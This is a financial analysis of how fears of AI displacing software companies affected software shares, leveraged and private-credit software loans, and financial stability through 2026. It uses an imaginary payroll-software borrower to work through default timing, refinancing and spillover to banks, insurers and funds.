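When a software company gets into trouble, it is often impossible to pick out one cause. At Quillmere, the imaginary payroll-software company described earlier, a 10% cut in users reduced earnings to $100 million a year, just above its $92 million of interest. If it also needs $30 million a year for taxes and investment, it falls $22 million short.

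In 2021, when benchmark interest rates were close to zero, the same debt would have cost about $60 million a year. Changing any one of the three conditions would have saved the company:

| Situation | Earnings | Interest | Taxes and investment | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer users, higher rates, full debt | $100 million | $92 million | $30 million | −$22 million |
| No loss of users | $150 million | $92 million | $30 million | $28 million |
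| Benchmark rate still near zero | $100 million | $60 million | $30 million | $10 million |
| Half as much debt | $100 million | $46 million | $30 million | $24 million |

Three borrowers were under strain in early 2026, but none is a clear case of AI putting a company out of business.

The best evidence of lost business is at SonicWall, where revenue fell about 15%. But a security company can lose customers to ordinary competitors, and a fall in revenue doesn't show where they went.

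Private lenders had refused to refinance **Sophos**, another security company, even at a much higher yield. If they refused out of fear of AI, then AI contributed to Sophos's trouble whether or not the company had lost any customers to it. Extending the old loan might also count as a default under a broad definition, even if Sophos kept paying interest.

**Perforce** makes tools for programmers, so coding agents could plausibly affect its sales. Its immediate difficulty was its second-lien loan due in 2027. The amount of debt ranking ahead of that loan matters as much to its lenders as the threat from AI.

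Companies like Sophos or Perforce are therefore likely to fail first, since they need new money soon. Their failures would be weak evidence that AI is destroying software businesses, because a company with the same customers and less debt might have survived.

### How long before a company misses a payment?

Suppose Quillmere's customers have three-year contracts, and a third of them come up for renewal each year. From now on, each customer renews for 10% fewer users. Quillmere has $40 million in the bank, its running costs stay the same, and it still needs $122 million a year for interest, taxes and investment.

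| Year | Revenue | Earnings | Cash gained or lost | Cash at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cuts | $500 million | $150 million | – | $40 million |
| 1 | $483 million | $133 million | +$11 million | $51 million |
| 2 | $467 million | $117 million | −$5 million | $46 million |
| 3 | $450 million | $100 million | −$22 million | $24 million |
| 4 | $450 million | $100 million | −$22 million | $2 million |
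| 5 | $450 million | $100 million | −$22 million | Runs out |

Quillmere misses its first payment in the fifth year. It could last longer by cutting staff, or fail sooner if customers left altogether, but a lag of several years would be normal. In December 2026, ten months after the rout, Quillmere would still be adding to its cash. We should therefore expect few software defaults in 2026 whether or not AI is taking these companies' customers. Revenue and renewals at the smaller private companies would be much better evidence.

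Lenders can make the lag longer. Suppose that in the fourth year they let Quillmere pay half of its loan interest in kind. Quillmere then gains $14 million of cash that year instead of losing $22 million, gains another $12 million in the fifth year, and never misses a payment. The change in loan terms in year four might count as a default under a broad definition, but not under a narrow one.

Switching to payment in kind partway through a loan is a worse sign than agreeing to it at the start, because it more often means the borrower is short of cash.

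The delay may help both sides if Quillmere uses the time to win new customers. Otherwise the lenders' problem grows. By the end of the fifth year, the loan has risen from $800 million to $874 million. Including the bonds, Quillmere owes 10.7 times its earnings, up from 6.7 times before its customers began cutting users. If the loan falls due then, Quillmere will have to find someone willing to refinance it.

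## How have software shares and loans fared since, and why do they differ?

By early December 2026, software shares as a group had recovered most of the year's losses, but software loan prices were about as low as in March. The main reason is probably that the shares and the loans belong to different companies, and the borrowers have far more debt. Higher interest rates then made that debt more expensive.

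### Shares fell until April and then recovered

Software shares reached their low two months after the February rout. On 9 April, the iShares software ETF had its lowest close since November 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Software Slumps Anew With Growth Hopes ‘Dashed on the Rocks’* (2026). The ETF rose 41% from 13 April to 12 October, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 rose 13% (Ehsan, *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April*, 2026).

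| Date | ETF price | Change since the start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April | about $77 | −27% |
| 30 June | $90.21 | −15% |
| 12 October | $111.31 | +5% |
| Reported on 25 November | about $95 | about −10% |
| 2 December | $100.47 | −5% |

Ehsan's figures imply the ETF began the year at about $105.70. The June price comes from FinancialContent's *iShares S&P Software Index Fund* (2026), the November loss from 中财网's *AI重创软件股 650亿债务墙2028逼近* (2026), and the December price from the fund's iShares page. The ETF had lost 15% in January, so on 2 December it was worth more than when Anthropic announced its plug-ins. Wheatley reported that Salesforce fell sharply after publishing its results that evening, but the December price doesn't include that fall.

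It isn't clear how much of the recovery came from better business results. Jose (2026), in *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*, pointed to a sharp rise in profit forecasts. Ehsan thought investors were mostly paying more for similar profits, because software profit growth rarely speeds up enough to explain a 41% gain in six months, but he gave no valuation figures.

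Salesforce's best day supports Ehsan's view. Its shares rose 23% on 27 August, although its quarterly revenue had grown only 6.4% excluding the Informatica acquisition, according to 鲍's *Salesforce大涨23%引爆SaaS反弹，华尔街重新押注传统软件*. The company expected growth to pick up slightly. Jackson Ader, an analyst at the investment bank KeyBanc, called the results decent but unspectacular and said investors were realising that the industry would survive.

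Much of that rally has since reversed. Investors sold software shares on 16 October because they worried about who would pay for the AI build-out, according to Moadel's *Enterprise Software Stocks Fall as AI Financing Worries Spread* (2026). The next fall had more to do with the software business itself. ServiceNow dropped 19% before the market opened on 29 October after forecasting slower contract growth, and Salesforce and Workday fell with it (Moadel, 2026, *ServiceNow Tumbles 19% as Slower Contract Growth Overshadows Raised AI Target*).

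By 17 November the ETF was at its lowest in more than three months (每日经济新闻's *美国软件公司股价下跌，赛富时下跌5.7%*, 2026). Salesforce lost 16% in a week, and ServiceNow was down almost 43% for the year (AktienCheck's *Salesforce Aktie*, 2026).

### Loans stayed cheap

Software loans were still down about 6% for the year at the end of June, when the ETF was already recovering. Loan prices also rose for a time but then fell back, EconoTimes reported in late November. Yields on software loans had risen from about 9% early in the year to above 13%. A four-year loan that pays 9% interest yields 13% if bought at 88 cents on the dollar, close to the average price of software loans in early March.

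Axios reported in October that $131 billion of American leveraged loans were trading below 80 cents on the dollar, the most since May 2020 (Peck and Phillips, 2026, *Stress in the system*). The figure, from PitchBook's analysis of the Morningstar index, covers all industries. Software companies owed 32% of it, or about $42 billion, roughly the same as the record $40.5 billion in March.

The distressed share of the whole index had risen to 8.3%, from 4.3% at the end of 2025. About 22% of software loans, which make up 12% of the index, were distressed, compared with about 6% of other loans. Bloomberg had counted $144.4 billion of distressed loans in February, but in a different index, so its figure doesn't show that distress has fallen since.

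JPMorgan's strategists counted $139.8 billion of loans trading at or below 80 cents on the dollar in early October. Loans trading below 60 cents had risen from $40 billion to $65 billion in a year, according to 李's *美国严重不良贷款规模已升至2020年以来最高水平*. CDK Global, Qlik and Quest Software were among the largest distressed borrowers.

### The shares and the loans belong to different companies

The ETF gives more weight to larger companies, and some of its companies have lost much more than the ETF's modest loss suggests. 中财网 reported in late November that Salesforce, Adobe, ServiceNow, HubSpot and Intuit had lost between 25% and 60% of their value in 2026. If companies like these made up a quarter of the ETF and had fallen 40% on average, they would have lowered its price by 10%, so a total loss of 10% would mean that the other companies had broken even as a group.

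The gap was already visible in April, when an index of SaaS companies had lost almost 40%. Security companies later did much better. Before the December results, an analyst at William Blair told MarketWatch that investors had stopped seeing AI as a threat to these companies and started seeing their products as necessary for using it (*Salesforce earnings will give a status check*, 2026). On the day Salesforce rose 23%, the security companies CrowdStrike and Okta rose 20.5% and 29% after publishing their results.

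But Sophos also sells security software, and its talks with private lenders about refinancing its debt fell through, Vukelj reported. The amount of debt seems to matter at least as much as the product. The debt-research firm 9fin modeled a SaaS company that owes seven times its earnings and keeps 35 to 40 cents of each dollar of revenue as earnings. If its gross margin fell by 5 percentage points, it would keep 30 to 35 cents and owe 8 to 8.2 times its earnings. If revenue growth also slowed from 15% to 5%, 9fin expected it to owe more than nine times its earnings.

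PitchBook found that private equity firms owned 84% of the software companies under stress. But companies with such owners owe nearly 78% of all software loans, so the 84% figure is weaker evidence than it seems that private equity ownership is linked to stress.

Loan prices are easier to understand if private borrowers have lost as much value as ServiceNow. Quillmere, the imaginary payroll-software company, would then be worth $1.7 billion instead of $3 billion, and its $1 billion of debt would be 58% of its value instead of 33%. The ETF's price is therefore a poor guide to how safe these loans are.

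### Higher interest rates

In early November, interest rates were high and expected to rise further. The ten-year US government bond yielded about 4.9%, and Bank of America expected the Federal Reserve to raise its rate by a quarter of a point in both December and March, according to 金融界's *AI颠覆一切”撞上再融资压力* (2026).

If benchmark rates rise by one percentage point, a company with $1 billion of floating-rate debt pays another $10 million a year in interest. Higher rates should also hurt shares, even those of companies with no debt, because investors put a lower value on distant profits. In the earlier valuation example, raising the required return from 9% to 10% lowered a company's value by a fifth.

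Software shares nevertheless rose on 23 September, when long-term government bond yields were at their highest in nearly two decades, as Moadel reported in *Enterprise Software Stocks Rally as Tech Tape Slides* (2026). That is only one day, but the ETF gained over 9% in the month to 12 October. Shareholders must have become more optimistic about something else, such as profits or the threat from AI.

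Interest rates also can't explain why software loans did worse than other leveraged loans, since nearly all leveraged loans have floating rates. In January software loans yielded about one percentage point more than the whole market, and later in the year the difference grew to more than three points. If software yields rose from 9% to 13%, the whole market's yield must have risen from about 8% to 10%, so roughly half of the increase was common to the market and the rest was specific to software.

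The second half reflects interest rates as well as fear of AI, because software companies have more debt than most borrowers and the same rise in rates hurts them more. The first half may include greater worry about borrowers in general as well as the effect of rates.

### Lenders gain little from a recovery

AI might help a software company sell more, or it might take away its customers. Suppose a company owes 40 and will be worth either 70 or 50 when the loan falls due, with equal chances. AI then widens the range to 100 or 20. The average value is still 60, but the lenders and owners no longer expect the same amounts:

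| Possible values | Lenders receive | Lenders' average | Owners' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 or 50 | 40 or 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 100 or 20 | 40 or 20 | 30 | 30 |

The owners gain exactly what the lenders lose. But if the company owed only 5, the owners could expect 55 on average in both cases. The largest companies in the ETF have little debt, so this gain can't explain much of the ETF's rise.

The limit on what lenders can gain also doesn't explain why loans stayed near 88 cents on the dollar, because a buyer at that price would still make 12 cents, plus interest, if the loan recovered fully. Lenders must therefore still expect losses or be demanding a higher return for the risk of losses. CCC loans had lost 1.97% for the year by early October, even counting interest, while every better-rated group had made money.

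### The loans due in 2028 and 2029

Many buyouts in 2021 and 2022 were financed with seven-year loans, with most of the principal due at the end. As a result, about $65 billion of software loans, or about a third of those in the Morningstar index, fall due in 2028 and 2029. About $45 billion of that is rated B-minus or lower.

Suppose a company owes $1 billion at 9% and has to refinance at 13%. Its yearly interest rises from $90 million to $130 million. If it earns $150 million a year before interest and needs $30 million of that for taxes and investment, it goes from having $30 million left over to being $10 million short. To keep its interest bill at $90 million, it could borrow only about $692 million, so its owners would have to provide the other $308 million.

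Refinancing the whole $65 billion at rates 4 percentage points higher would add $2.6 billion a year in interest. Most companies would have to refinance well before the due date, because lenders and auditors become nervous when a large loan falls due within a year. Companies with loans due in 2028 may therefore need new lenders during 2027.

Published estimates of the debt falling due vary greatly because they cover different borrowers:

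| Amount | Due | Debt included | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $65 billion | 2028 and 2029 | Software leveraged loans | EconoTimes |
| More than $100 billion | No dates given | Software debt | JPMorgan, in 李 |
| More than $200 billion | By the end of 2028 | Technology loans and high-yield bonds | Bloomberg |
| About $300 billion | 2028 and 2029 | Leveraged loans to private equity-owned companies in all industries | EconoTimes |
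| $386 billion | 2028 and 2029 | Software debt in S&P Global's data | Struta |

Bloomberg's *Private Markets’ Software Pain Is About to Get a Lot Worse* (2026) gave the $200 billion estimate in April. Struta's much larger total comes from the data on software acquisitions described earlier.

### Are lenders still making software loans?

Lenders are still financing software companies, but mostly ones they already lend to. Market sources told Vukelj that most private credit deals for software companies in 2026 were refinancings or extensions by existing lenders, and that new lenders were hard to attract. Software's share of direct lending to private equity-owned companies was 15%, down from 22% in 2025.

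Some borrowers can still get good terms. Highspot and Seismic raised more than $600 million for their merger at a spread of 4.75 points, with early loan conditions based on recurring revenue rather than earnings. Lenders were also considering an $800 million loan for Brookfield's purchase of Actimize, which makes financial compliance software, because they thought AI was less likely to replace its software. Calero paid more, borrowing $350 million from Comvest at a spread of 6.5 points to repay its previous lenders.

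With these spreads and a 4% benchmark rate, the merged company would pay 8.75% interest and Calero would pay 10.5%. Both rates are well below 13% because lenders can choose which companies get new loans, while the 13% yield also reflects old loans to companies that may be unable to get new ones. The $40 million example therefore describes a weak borrower rather than a typical company taking out a new loan.

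Companies that can't refinance can ask lenders for more time. Sophos postponed the due dates on $1.66 billion and €450 million of loans around the start of October, and the security company Proofpoint did the same with $4.3 billion in July. Market participants told Octus that they expected new software loans to have shorter terms, higher interest, stricter contracts and more repayment before the final due date. Earlier repayment reduces the lenders' risk, but it takes cash that the borrower might need to adapt to AI.

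Other companies negotiate restructurings to avoid bankruptcy. Barclays' credit strategists warned that lenders often do badly in these deals and that investors had begun to allow for this in loan prices, Peck reported.

### Who expects more trouble?

The 13% yield and the $65 billion of maturities come from Apollo's chief economist, according to 中财网. Apollo's *The Distress in Software Is About To Get Worse* blames both AI and high interest rates. Apollo manages credit funds and makes loans, so it would benefit if new borrowers had to pay more. But it would lose fees if such warnings led investors to withdraw from its funds.

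Hedge funds have a clearer interest in low loan prices. Tony Yoseloff of Davidson Kempner said in November that private credit had bigger problems than public markets, citing high rates, slower growth and the debt due in 2027 and 2028. His firm was looking for sound loans with returns in the mid-teens. Farallon, another hedge fund, saw opportunities in CCC debt. Both firms could be right about the risks and still profit from other lenders' pessimism.

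JPMorgan, which arranges and trades loans, forecast a 4.5% default rate on leveraged loans in 2026. Marina Lukatsky of PitchBook, which sells financial data, called refinancing "a significant risk" because 53% of distressed loans across all industries fall due within three years. Neither firm depends on loan prices falling, but warnings about risk help sell research.

Most forecasts for shares came from investment banks and brokers, which earn money when clients trade. Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson told MarketWatch that a normal quarter, with results slightly above expectations, should lift Salesforce's shares. Salesforce then reported faster revenue growth than analysts expected, but its shares fell because its forecast for the next quarter was weak.

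## Could losses on software debt spread through the financial system?

Investors lost far more on software shares in 2026 than they are likely to lose on software loans. American shares were worth about $83 trillion at the end of 2025, compared with $1.5 trillion for leveraged loans, according to the Federal Reserve. But a smaller loss can do wider damage if it falls on banks, insurers or funds that owe money to others.

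### How large could the losses be?

In February, Morgan Stanley's credit strategists estimated how many borrowers might default if AI seriously harmed software companies. In their worst case, 6 to 9% of leveraged loans and 8 to 12% of loans held by BDCs would eventually default, according to Alpert's *Where the Risk Is in Software Lending*. The BDC figures are higher because software and computer services made up about 30% of BDC portfolios by their estimate, compared with 16% of leveraged loans.

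Lenders usually recover part of what a defaulting company owes, so the loss is smaller than the default rate:

loss rate = default rate × (1 − recovery rate)

If 9% of loans default and lenders recover 60 cents on the dollar, they lose 3.6% of the total amount lent (9% × 40%). Alpert gives no recovery rate for Morgan Stanley's scenario, so the 60% is an assumption. It may be too high for software companies, whose main assets are code and customer contracts.

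JPMorgan's forecast of a 4.5% default rate on leveraged loans in 2026 is a useful comparison:

| Scenario | Loans | Defaults | Loss if lenders recover 60% | Loss if they recover 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley's worst case, leveraged loans | $1,549 billion | 6 to 9% | $37 to 56 billion | $56 to 84 billion |
| Morgan Stanley's worst case, BDCs | about $550 billion | 8 to 12% | $18 to 26 billion | $26 to 40 billion |
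| JPMorgan's forecast for 2026, leveraged loans | $1,549 billion | 4.5% | $28 billion | $42 billion |

JPMorgan's forecast covers one year, while Morgan Stanley's figures are cumulative. Two years at JPMorgan's rate would bring defaults to 9%, the top of Morgan Stanley's range, so that worst case is less remote than it sounds.

An investor with a varied pool of loans could absorb such losses, because a loan that pays 8 or 9% a year earns more than the 3.6% loss in six months. Investors in funds that borrow would lose a larger share of their money. The hypothetical BDC with $100 million of loans and $50 million of debt would lose $4.8 million, or almost 10% of its net asset value, if 12% of its loans defaulted and it recovered 60% of the amount owed on them.

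Morgan Stanley also described a better outcome, in which private equity firms sell their software companies and the lenders are repaid, but it could not say when takeovers would pick up again.

### Is the oil price fall a good comparison?

Morgan Stanley's strategists compared software with energy. When oil prices fell about ten years earlier, about a quarter of energy borrowers defaulted, and spreads on high-yield bonds from other industries roughly doubled.

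If a quarter of software loans defaulted, the defaults would amount to 4% of the leveraged loan market and 7.5% of BDC portfolios. Leveraged loan defaults would reach the worst case of 6 to 9% only if software did worse than energy did or companies in other industries defaulted too.

The wider rise in borrowing costs could matter as much as the defaults. In mid-February, the average high-yield spread was 2.98 percentage points. If it doubled, a company refinancing $1 billion of bonds would pay about $30 million more a year. The Federal Reserve counts $1.77 trillion of high-yield and unrated corporate bonds. As these came due and companies refinanced them, the extra interest would rise to about $53 billion a year, close to the one-time loss of $56 billion in the table.

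Software lenders have less reason than energy lenders to hope for a rebound. A lender that took over a bankrupt oil producer could leave the oil in the ground until the price recovered. If Quillmere's customers had moved their payroll to an AI agent, lenders that took over the company would own a program that few people want, and it would probably lose more value while they waited.

In other ways, software debt is safer than oil producers' debt. A fall in the oil price hurts every producer at once, but AI helps some software companies and harms others, and contracts delay the loss of revenue. The earlier rise in spreads also had other causes, including worries about China's economy.

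So far, spreads elsewhere have not followed the energy pattern. High-yield spreads had risen only slightly by November, and corporate bond spreads were still below their long-term median, according to 第一财经's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Federal Reserve's November report. The energy comparison is therefore more useful for estimating defaults than for predicting how far trouble will spread, and it may lead lenders to overestimate recoveries.

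### Banks that lend to private credit funds

National authorities reported about $220 billion in bank credit lines to private credit funds to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), including money the funds hadn't yet borrowed. The FSB says commercial estimates range from $270 billion to $500 billion. Continuum Economics quotes an IMF estimate of $497 billion for mid-2025, but this includes lending to private equity. The FSB considers even the larger estimates small compared with banks' total assets and their core capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first.

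Banks also lose money only after the funds' own investors have lost theirs. If software made up 30% of the imaginary BDC's loans and all those loans became worthless, the fund would still have $70 million to repay its $50 million of debt. A fund that specialises in software gives its banks less protection. With 90% of its money in software, the same BDC could not repay its banks in full if it recovered less than about 44 cents on the dollar on those loans.

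Banks can also lose money less directly. Many give credit lines to companies that also borrow from private credit funds. If Quillmere had an unused $100 million line, it would probably draw on it when it ran short of cash, so the bank would be lending the most just before a default.

Some banks also use synthetic risk transfers, in which they pay outside investors to cover part of the losses on a pool of loans. Private credit funds are major buyers of these deals, according to The Asian Banker's *FSB flags supervisory data gaps across 2t private credit market*. Suppose one bank pays a fund to cover the first $80 million of losses on $1 billion of loans, and a second bank has lent the fund half of that $80 million. The first bank is safer, but some of the risk has moved to the second bank instead of leaving the banking system.

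The FSB found that some banks struggle to total their exposures or to test them against a crisis, according to American Banker's *Private credit opacity poses risk to financial system*. A bank may have lent to Quillmere, to three of its BDC lenders and to its private equity owner through three different departments.

Banks' lending to the AI industry is much larger than their known lending to private credit funds. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to companies involved in financing advanced computing, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). If AI succeeds at the expense of software companies, those loans should mostly do well, which would offset some of the losses on software. But if AI becomes cheap and widely used without earning much for its developers, banks could lose money on both AI and software.

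### Insurers

Life insurers buy private loans because they can wait a long time for their money. A customer saving for a pension may not collect it for 20 years, so an insurer rarely has to sell a loan in a hurry.

But insurers have much less capital relative to their assets than private credit funds do. Suppose an insurer has $10 of capital for every $100 of assets and holds 5% of its assets in software loans. If those loans lose 10% of their value, the insurer loses 0.5% of its assets but 5% of its capital. The Federal Reserve found that the largest American life insurers' leverage was in the top quarter of its historical range.

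Estimates of insurers' software lending are harder to find than estimates for banks or BDCs. Some insurers belong to private equity groups and invest through those groups' credit funds. The insurer, the fund and the owner may answer to regulators in different countries. Many private loans have only private credit ratings, which outsiders can't check. If a rating is too high and is later cut, the insurer may have to hold more capital just when it has made a loss.

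British insurers' exposure is still modest, according to the Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026). But some plan to buy more private loans, and American private capital firms have recently acquired two large British life insurers.

### Funds that have to sell

Most private credit funds don't let investors withdraw money for seven to ten years, so they can't suffer a run. The Federal Reserve estimates that perpetual-life BDCs and interval funds, which do allow withdrawals, hold about 20% of net assets in private credit.

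If each of these funds paid out 5% of its net assets in a quarter, they would pay out about $12 billion in total. If they raised all of it by selling leveraged loans, they would have to sell 0.8% of that market every quarter. Buyers could probably absorb this in a normal year, but it would be harder in a market like February's, when few investors wanted software loans.

Sales like these could lower the price of loans that have nothing to do with software. The funds keep some leveraged loans because these are easier to sell than private loans. A fund whose investors are worried about software may therefore sell a chemical company's loan.

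A fund's own lenders can also force it to sell. Suppose the imaginary BDC's banks will lend it no more than 60% of the value of its loans. While the loans are worth $100 million, the limit is $60 million and the fund's $50 million of debt is within it. If the loans fall to $80 million, the limit drops to $48 million and the fund has to repay $2 million. If many funds sell loans at the same time to repay their debt, they may push prices down further and force more repayments.

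BDC managers can limit forced loan sales by refusing withdrawals altogether, and CLOs don't face withdrawals. The main danger is that funds own loans to the same companies, so when one fund sells a loan or marks it down, others may have to lower their valuations even if their investors are willing to wait.

### Less credit for other companies

Private credit provides about a third of the debt of American companies rated below investment grade, not counting bank loans. Many of these companies have nothing to do with software, but they would still find it harder to borrow if their lenders lost money.

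A fund that borrows has to cut its lending by more than it loses. After the $4.8 million loss in the earlier example, the imaginary BDC has $45.2 million of its investors' money left. To keep its debt to no more than $1 for each of those dollars, it can hold only $90.4 million of loans, so it has to shrink by $9.6 million, twice the loss. If all BDCs did the same, a $26 billion loss would reduce their lending by about $53 billion.

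That is only about 0.4% of the total debt of American non-financial companies. But the cuts would fall mainly on smaller and riskier borrowers, which often can't issue bonds. The Federal Reserve warned in May that these companies could find other credit expensive or hard to get.

Companies can also lose access to credit when lenders become more cautious, even if the lenders haven't lost money. Some banks in Britain have been examining their exposure to private markets more closely since the failures of Market Financial Solutions, a mortgage lender, and the American companies First Brands and Tricolor. The Bank of England blamed those failures on weak lending standards, high debt and complex structures, and there were allegations of fraud. The failures had little to do with AI, but they show that banks can lose money alongside private lenders.

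### How well protected are the lenders?

The main argument that private credit is resilient is that most funds borrow little. *Private Credit, Balance Sheets and Financial Stability* (Matvos, Piskorski and Seru, 2026) reports that equity typically makes up 65 to 80% of the funds' assets, compared with about 10% at American banks. At a fund with 65% equity, the loans would have to lose almost two thirds of their value before the banks that lend to the fund lost anything. The funds also last 10 to 12 years, longer than most of their loans, so they can usually wait for borrowers to repay. Most of the loans are also secured.

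By this argument, a risky software loan is less dangerous to the financial system when a fund makes it than when a bank does. A 10% loss would wipe out a typical bank's equity but cost the fund's investors about 12 to 15% of their money. *Private credit does not pose material financial stability risks*, by the fund managers' lobby group MFA, cites the Federal Reserve's 2025 stress tests as further evidence, but those tests came before the software selloff.

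The averages leave out some weak points, though. BDCs have only about 50% equity, and in most estimates they have the highest share of software loans of any lender. A software loan can also involve several layers of borrowing, because the company and the fund that lent to it both have debt, and some of the fund's investors may have borrowed too. Collateral also gives lenders less protection when it consists of software that customers no longer want.

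A few large BDCs also hold most of the sector's software loans, and many BDCs lend to the same companies, so spreading money across ten funds protects an investor less than it seems to.

Poor disclosure makes it hard to decide between these arguments. *U.S. Private Credit Vehicles* (Stefanescu 2026), as reported by EconoTimes, puts the assets of US private credit funds at about $1.9 trillion at the end of 2025, including $940 billion in private debt funds. The Federal Reserve's May report counts only $1.4 trillion of private credit loans. The FSB's estimate for the whole world is $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Some of the difference comes from definitions. The US Treasury's Office of Financial Research also includes loans for property and infrastructure (OFR 2026).

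The protection looks strong enough for banks to survive Morgan Stanley's worst case if losses are confined to software. The outcome is less clear if a recession hits other borrowers at the same time, because lenders' losses would be larger and nobody knows exactly where they would fall.

### What have the authorities concluded?

The International Monetary Fund's April *Global Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes private credit as a growing vulnerability but a less urgent one than government debt, because funds that allow withdrawals are still a moderate share of the market. On AI, the foreword expresses concern about the debt that companies take on to build it, not about loans to the companies it might replace.

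In May, the Federal Reserve was more specific about software, calling it the largest sector in private credit portfolios. It judged that further withdrawals posed "limited and manageable" risks to financial stability. That conclusion concerns whether funds can pay departing investors and doesn't address how many software companies will default. Half of the 20 market participants surveyed in the spring named private credit as a risk, up from 22% the previous autumn.

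The FSB published a more critical report the same month. It found signs of stress, including rising defaults, and singled out the sale of private credit to individual investors, according to Insurance Journal's *FSB Watchdog Flags Risks in Banks’ Growing Private Credit Ties* (2026). It also warned that private lending was concentrated in technology, healthcare and services (Roland, 2026, *FSB says private credit risk found in firms’ links with banks*).

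The Bank of England made the clearest statement about software in July, when it said that risky credit markets were heavily concentrated in sectors such as software, where AI might damage established companies' profits, and that trouble at unlisted BDCs could spread to other credit markets. The effect on Britain had been limited so far. The Bank has been running an exercise with financial companies to see how they would behave in a private market crisis, which could supply some of the missing information.

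On 1 October, Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook said private credit did not seem to be adding to the risks facing the financial system for now, but that regulators needed more information about it (Volkova, 2026, *Fed's Cook downplays systemic risks posed by private credit*).

The November reports focused more on the debts of companies building AI. The Federal Reserve again called the banking system sound, although investors were still leaving BDCs. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) found that euro area banks had no material exposure to a fall in AI-related assets but could lose money through their links with other financial companies. Its headline risks were AI valuations, government finances, and geopolitical and trade tensions, not software loans.

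The Bank of England said in its November report that weaknesses in private credit remained, but that trouble had spread little between markets. It also warned that AI financing was linking more of the financial system. By October 2026, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing that year, according to the Federal Reserve. That is nearly three times the $235 billion of software loans in the American leveraged loan market. Private credit funds lend to both industries, so losses on data centres could leave them with less money to refinance software companies in 2027 and 2028.
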